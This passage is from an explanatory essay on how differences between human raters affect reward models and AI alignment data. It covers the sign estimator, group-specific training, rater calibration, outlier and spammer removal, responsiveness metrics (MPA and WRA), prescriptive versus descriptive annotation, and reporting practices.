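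Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini real people's survey answers and asked it how likely each person was to prefer one response to another. A reward can be represented as a direction in a space of features. Standard training produced a direction 63° away from the true average of the 200 people's utilities, and the sign estimator reduced the angle to 41°. It also reduced the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 12% to 8%. The simulated tastes weren't exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption of symmetry.

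The sign estimator fails in the example with two groups, though, because tastes there are lopsided. X wins 53% of the comparisons, so the estimator would also choose X. It corrects the weights that standard training gives to different people, but it can't show that a minority cares far more if the only evidence is which response people picked. It also keeps s_j at 1 for everyone, so the average it estimates still treats a rater's consistency as strength of preference. Separating the two requires evidence other than choices between responses, such as willingness to pay.

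### Training on one group's ratings

If nobody corrects for differences between raters, the people who rate the responses can shape how a model behaves. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this effect. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender. They rated toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

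Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on different groups' ratings, using the same number from each group. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Training on women's ratings produced responses 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores about 5 points higher than training on conservatives', and the gap between training on white and Black participants' ratings was similar.

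These experiments show that differences between raters persist after training, but they don't separate opinion from scale use. The trained models' scores are similarly ambiguous, because GPT-4o-mini provided all of them. A model trained on Black participants' ratings may have scored lower because it was less emotionally aware, or because those participants recognized emotional awareness where GPT-4o-mini didn't. Ali and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' standard may also have differed from the participants'.

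People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings in every group. This fits Raj's finding that demographic characteristics explain little about how individuals score. Groups can differ on average even though most of the variation lies between members of the same group, so a reward for each group is a poor substitute for a reward for each person.

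Ali and colleagues also tested coarser ratings. They merged the five answers into three (disagree, neutral and agree), then into two by dropping the neutral ones. Relative to an untrained model, training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for two-point ratings. The difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" therefore carried some useful information, even though people differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale. But the participants all answered on a five-point scale, so the experiment doesn't test how people would answer with fewer options. The two-point version also had less data, which may account for part of its smaller reduction.

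The method of handling disagreement made a larger difference. At least two people had rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

| What the model trained on | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

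The last method did badly at least partly because it threw away most of the data. Keeping every rating also gave the model about three times as many examples as keeping one rating per response. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging worked much better than relying on a single rater, even though both leave one rating per response.

Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should treat disagreement as information. That seems right for reducing toxicity. But averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping every one, and averaging can hide disagreement, since three ratings of 3 have the same average as ratings of 1, 3 and 5. Dissenting raters can therefore improve a single reward for everyone even when their disagreement is no longer visible in the training data.

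## How calibration can impose one standard on all raters

Developers can also deal with differences between raters before training a reward model on their scores, by giving raters rules, training them and removing those whose scores don't fit. Each step compares raters with a reference, such as a rulebook, an answer key or the average of the other raters. A rater who differs from the reference may be careless, have misunderstood the task or have a different opinion, and the usual checks measure the difference without identifying its cause.

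Suppose Ben joins a project that scores news summaries from 1 to 7. He reads every summary carefully but thinks most of them bury the main fact, so he scores them about two points lower than Ana does.

### Guidelines, practice rounds and gold questions

Guidelines reflect the judgment of whoever wrote them. If the guidelines require a 6 for any clear and accurate summary, Ben has to give such a summary a 6 even when he dislikes it, or break the rules.

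Detailed guidelines can make raters agree much more. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines, and 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech.

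The guidelines changed the question from what the rater thinks to what the rules imply, though they probably didn't change how 20 people felt about the posts. The short definition didn't change the question, and the people who used it didn't differ systematically from the first group in which posts they disagreed about. A developer who gives raters a one-paragraph definition may therefore mistakenly believe that everyone is applying it, and blame the raters when they disagree.

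*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a method in which raters record which guideline they applied to each item. The developer could then see whether Ben gave a 3 under a rule about missing information or one of his own.

During practice rounds, raters score sample items and a trainer tells them what the scores should have been, using the trainer's own judgment as the standard. If Ben keeps scoring low, he either learns to add two points or doesn't get the work, and in both cases his opinion never reaches the dataset. Normalization removes the same opinion, but a developer who keeps the raw scores can recover it. After training, the developer can't, because Ben never recorded the scores he would otherwise have given.

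Educational testing companies rely heavily on this kind of training. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe large pools of experienced raters, the vast majority of whom are aligned on one rubric. That is an achievement if the rubric is right. *Human gold standards are built, not given*, in the Hindustan Times, gives an example of an inadequate rubric. A chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. If the rubric covers only factual accuracy, well-trained raters will all pass the answer, and a rater who fails it for the omission will seem to need more training.

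An AI model can also act as the trainer. The Hindustan Times article describes a controlled experiment in which crowdworkers labelled subjective items with or without a model's suggested answer. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but they made them more confident and moved their answers towards the model's.

Many projects mix gold questions, which have a known answer, into the rating work. Raters are compared with whoever wrote the answer key, and those who miss too many questions may lose the job or have their scores discarded. How fair this is depends on how much opinion the answers involve. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate online comments and then to recall which term the survey had used for them. An attentive person would remember the term, "toxic", whatever their views on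 toxicity. Neutral anchors such as circles also avoid penalizing raters for their opinions.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) used checks that were closer to the raters' opinions. Raters judged the harmfulness of about 50 AI-generated images each, along with five that were meant to be completely harmless, such as a photo of an Irish dog. A sincere rater would be unlikely to call the dog photo harmful. But the project also flagged raters who answered "not harmful" more than 35 times, because someone could pass all the checks by giving that answer to everything.

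A tolerant rater could give the same pattern of answers. Most of the safety-trained raters who had previously judged the images called 76% of them safe. Someone who marked exactly those images and the five checks "not harmful" would give that answer about 43 times and trigger the flag. The flag led only to a manual review, in which reviewers considered the rater's comments and time per image before discarding anything.

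### Flagging and removing outliers

Projects also look for raters whose scores are unusual compared with those of the other raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest estimating each rater's severity with the Rasch model and flagging anyone in the lowest or highest 2.5%, so that trainers know whom to retrain.

To see whom such a rule selects, suppose 1,000 raters score the same content and the project applies it to their mean scores. For 970 of them, the means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The other 30 object to the content, and their means follow N(−2,1). The rule flags the 25 lowest and the 25 highest, so the lower cut-off, t, satisfies

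970·Φ(t) + 30·Φ(t + 2) = 25

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The solution is about −2.22, which gives these expected numbers:

| | Raters | Flagged as low | Flagged as high | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 970 | 13 | 25 | 4% |
| Object to the content | 30 | 12 | 0 | 41% |

Objectors are only 3% of the raters but about half of those flagged at the low end. If the project removes all 50 flagged raters and then applies the rule again to the remaining 950, it will have lost about 17 of the 30 objectors. It could continue indefinitely, since any set of raters has a lowest 2.5%, even if all are excellent.

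Retraining raters who object to the standard could distort the data more than removing them. Removing a rater leaves out her opinion, but training her to score like everyone else turns her scores into extra evidence for an opinion she rejects.

The rule also misses many careless raters, because someone who gives every response the most common score can have an ordinary average. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Balancing Quality and Variation* that this happens in practice. They tested three more sophisticated ways of finding careless or dishonest raters, whom they call spammers, on two datasets where earlier quality checks had already identified them. In one, 123 people had judged the safety of 350 items, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers had answered 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork, and 40 were spammers.

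Two of the methods score raters by their agreement with others. The third, MACE, estimates how often each rater gives the true answer instead of spamming. On the crowdworker survey, none of them classified raters more accurately than a rule that removed nobody, so wherever Fleisig and colleagues set the cut-off, each method removed at least as many genuine raters as spammers. On the safety data, MACE and one of the agreement methods did better than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5%, because beyond that point every method moved the average answers further from those of the genuine raters.

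The methods did badly partly because they are based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers had answer patterns much like other people's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always answers "no" will agree with the majority more often than a thoughtful dissenter will.

Another approach is to let each group have its own right answers. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE in this way, assuming that a rater either gives their group's true answer to an item or spams. Ivey and colleagues tested it on 150 simulated raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, with varying amounts of spam and disagreement between the groups. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Ivey and colleagues point out that using a model with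 a single true answer can lead a developer to mistake good raters for poor ones.

Their model still treats a rater who disagrees with her own group as a spammer. That is a strong assumption to make about real people. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, agreement within each ethnic group was only about 0.25 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement. The model also requires data on which group each rater belongs to, so it would help the 30 objectors only if the project had recorded something that distinguished them from the other raters.

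Raters who remain after these steps may still have their scores adjusted for severity, usually relative to the average rater. Ben's scores then go up by an amount that depends on who else the project hired. If most of the raters cared as much as he does about buried facts, his severity would be close to zero, and the project would lower Ana's scores instead.

### Two references and two different outliers

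Mishra and colleagues show how much the choice of reference matters when raters judge harm. They start from the two-step model of rating described earlier, in which the perception comes first and the score second:

V_ij = f_j(V_i)

Here V_i is the true seriousness of the violation in item i, and f_j turns it into V_ij, its seriousness as rater j perceives it. The chance that the rater gives a score of at least k is

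P(S_ij ≥ k) = M_jk(V_ij)

where M_jk, which describes how the rater uses the scale, never falls as perceived seriousness rises. As with a rater's offset and general liking, scores reveal only the two functions combined.

Since nobody can observe true seriousness, Mishra and colleagues replace it with a yes-or-no reference, U, which is 1 for unsafe items and 0 for safe ones. They then use two measures of how well a rater's scores, S, respond to U.

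**Monotonic precision area** (MPA) measures whether higher scores reliably go with a greater chance that an item is unsafe. Let Precision(s) be P(U = 1 | S = s), the share of items with score s that the reference calls unsafe. For each score on a scale from 0 to K, the metric adds up how far this share exceeds the highest share reached so far at each lower score:

Y(s) = Σ [Precision(s) − max Precision(0, …, i)], summed over i from 0 to s − 1

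MPA = Σ Y(s) / (⌈(K + 1)/2⌉ · ⌊(K + 1)/2⌋), summed over s from 0 to K

The half-brackets mean rounding up and rounding down, so the divisor for a 0–4 scale is 3 × 2 = 6. Negative totals count as zero. Suppose 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the items that a rater scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are unsafe. The values of Y(s) are then 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.7, and the MPA is 3/6 = 0.5. If the shares were 10%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 70%, the MPA would fall to 0.4, because items scored 1, 2 and 3 would be equally likely to be unsafe according to the reference.

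**Weighted recall area** (WRA) measures how well the rater separates unsafe items from safe ones:

WRA = Σ P(S < s | U = 0) · P(S = s | U = 1), summed over s from 0 to K

This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Mishra and colleagues also take the harmonic mean of the two metrics.

How raters use the scale can affect both metrics. In a simulation, shifting some of the raters' scores downward hardly changed MPA but reduced WRA considerably. MPA, however, is lower for raters who leave scores unused. By its formula, someone who gave a 0 to every safe item and a 4 to every unsafe one would have a perfect WRA of 1 but an MPA of only 1/6. A rater who agrees completely with the reference can therefore have a low MPA because they use only the ends of the scale. This is a bigger risk for individual raters than for groups, whose combined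 scores are more likely to cover the whole scale.

Mishra and colleagues applied the metrics to two datasets. One was Rastogi and colleagues' collection of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. Rastogi's team recruited 637 raters in the United States and Britain, spread almost evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Raters from 20 to 30 of these groups scored each image for harm on a 0–4 scale. Five raters trained in safety policy also labelled each image safe or unsafe. The selection favoured images on which these experts disagreed, so the dataset contains more hard cases than is typical.

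With the experts as the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA. Their WRA was similar to other groups', so they distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well, but small increases in their scores corresponded less closely to the experts' judgments. For example, the share of unsafe images didn't rise steadily as East Asian raters' scores went from 1 to 2 to 3.

Mishra and colleagues then used the crowd as the reference. They left out the group they were assessing and converted everyone else's scores to yes-or-no answers, using each score from 1 to 4 in turn as the cut-off. This time the Black groups had the lowest MPA and the lowest WRA.

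The raters' scores were the same in both analyses, but a developer who took low responsiveness as a sign of poor work would doubt the Latinx and East Asian raters in one and the Black raters in the other. The metrics measure how closely a group's scores follow a particular reference, so they can't show by themselves that a group is bad at judging harm.

Even with the same reference, the result depended on the kind of harm. Judged against the experts, Latinx raters had the lowest combined score of the five ethnic groups on sexual images (0.44, compared with 0.53 for white raters). On images involving bias, they had the highest score, but only slightly (0.30, compared with 0.29 for white raters).

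Other results from the same images suggest that the Black raters weren't just careless. Rastogi and colleagues found that Black raters agreed with one another about as much as members of other ethnic groups did, but agreed less with outsiders than any other group did. Careless raters would have no reason to agree with one another. A shared way of using the scale could explain some of this pattern, but probably not all of it. When asked how harmful they personally found the images, Black raters gave an average score of 1.20 and white raters 0.77. When asked how harmful other people would find the same images, they averaged 1.35 and 1.15, so the gap shrank from 0.43 to 0.20. If the gap came only from one group's habit of giving higher numbers, it should have been about the same for both questions.

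Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may perceive harm differently from historically marginalized groups, while the experts' guidelines may cover those groups' concerns. This is plausible, but the dataset contains no demographic information about the experts, so nobody can separate the effect of their guidelines from that of their backgrounds. Rastogi and colleagues also found that the experts missed many biased images that the wider pool of raters considered harmful.

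The second dataset was Kumar and colleagues' collection of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment for toxicity on a five-point scale. The 17,280 raters were all in the United States and rated 20 comments each. Kumar and colleagues had found that, other things being equal, LGBTQ+ people had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic. People who regularly saw others being targeted online had 0.78 times the odds, perhaps because they had become used to it.

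Mishra and colleagues grouped these raters by age, sexuality and the importance of religion in their lives, and used only the crowd as a reference. MPA was lower for groups to whom religion was important and for LGBTQ+ groups. People aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores, and Mishra and colleagues think this group may know more of the slang on these sites. If so, greater responsiveness sometimes reflects better understanding. But with the crowd as the reference, sharing the crowd's opinions would raise a group's scores just as much.

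Mishra and colleagues warn that their metrics are "not designed as a means to exclude any groups who show lower responsiveness". They want developers to use the metrics to find where groups differ, then investigate why and set more inclusive training objectives. They also say numerical methods like theirs can't explain the differences, and recommend adding qualitative research.

One recommendation from Mishra and colleagues needs care for the same reason. They suggest that developers training a model to follow guidelines choose the most responsive raters from every group. But if the reference is the majority's judgment, the Black raters chosen will be those who agree most with that majority. The panel would still include every group, but it would lose much of the disagreement that made its diversity useful. When the aim is to learn from the crowd's own preferences, they instead advise developers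 to inspect the items on which a group differs and decide whether these reveal a distinct view of safety.

### When raters should share a standard

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation (labelling or rating data). In **prescriptive** annotation, raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines. In **descriptive** annotation, raters give their own beliefs so that the developer can learn how those beliefs vary. Calibrating raters to a common standard makes sense for prescriptive annotation but defeats the purpose of descriptive annotation.

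Legal and policy categories are the clearest case for prescriptive annotation. A social media company has to apply its content policy consistently, so whether it removes a post shouldn't depend on which moderator sees it. A moderator who thinks the policy is too strict can campaign to change it, but her labels should still follow it. Outsiders can also read and challenge written guidelines, which is much harder when the standard exists only in the raters' heads.

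Factual criteria also justify a shared standard. If an article says that 40 people attended a meeting and the summary says 400, the summary is wrong, and a rater who gives it full marks for accuracy has made a mistake. Ben can be held to the same rule on accuracy as everyone else and still have his own opinion about where the main fact belongs.

Careless raters are also a problem. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the raters in the two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues studied. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media about people who rate responses for OpenAI, under a headline accusing them of cheating with AI. If raters paste in a model's answers, keeping those answers doesn't protect human disagreement. But disagreement alone doesn't distinguish careless raters from Ben, so the best evidence against them comes from how they worked,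 such as responding impossibly fast or failing attention checks.

Finally, a stable standard makes comparisons over time possible. A developer who wants to know whether this month's model is better than last month's has good reason to hold raters to the same rules. The study of AI job interviewers illustrates this, because a harsher reviewer joined partway through.

Even in prescriptive annotation, a dissenting rater isn't necessarily wrong. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement as a call to action, since either the rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. No guidelines cover every case, and even detailed legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Their writers also have to choose which belief to encode, and can easily overlook minority views if nobody from the groups concerned takes part. A rater who keeps failing the chatbot answer without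 a deadline may have found a gap in the rubric.

In descriptive annotation, by contrast, the developer wants to keep differences of opinion but has no right answer to help distinguish them from mistakes. Descriptive annotation also takes more raters. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of beliefs about each item may require dozens or even hundreds. Simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology gave a lower figure for the narrower task of comparing two AI models reliably while capturing the range of human opinion. The Decoder reports in *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* that this generally took more than ten raters per item, while common practice is a majority vote among three to five.

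Problems arise when a project mixes the two approaches. It may ask raters how harmful they personally find a response, remove those who disagree with the majority, then describe the result as what people think. Röttger and colleagues use the phrase "undesirable middle ground" for data that neither capture a range of beliefs nor consistently apply a single one.

A developer who needs both kinds of information can ask raters first whether a response breaks a written policy and then how harmful they personally find it. The developer could train and check raters strictly on the first question and leave their answers to the second unchanged unless there is separate evidence of carelessness.

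### What a project can publish

Outsiders can judge a project's choices only if they know what it removed. The Hindustan Times describes an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long AI-generated texts. More than half didn't report whether the human raters agreed, and fewer than a third explained how the researchers resolved disagreements.

Raw scores, with a random code for each rater, are the most useful data to publish because other researchers can then apply a different correction or none. The data should include the raters whom the project removed, clearly marked. Rastogi and colleagues, for example, left low-quality raters out of their main results but kept them in the released dataset. Such data are rare. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that had both several answers to each question and the answers of known spammers. In several cases, the original researchers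 had lost the spammers' answers.

A project should also report its results before and after adjustment for each group of raters, together with the number of raters in each group and the share it removed. In the earlier example with groups H and G, this would reveal that centring had unblocked an item that group G rated as seriously harmful. In the flagging example, it would reveal that the project had flagged 41% of one group and 4% of the other, provided the project knew who objected to the content. (Detailed demographic data can identify people in small groups, so a project may have to combine some groups or restrict access to the data.)

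The project should give a reason for each rater it removes, such as "finished 50 images in four minutes", which is evidence of carelessness. Disagreement with the majority is not evidence of carelessness, so if it is the only reason, someone should first ask the rater to explain a few of the scores. The 30 objectors may share no trait that the project recorded. The results by group would then look fine, and only the objectors' own explanations would indicate why they gave low scores.
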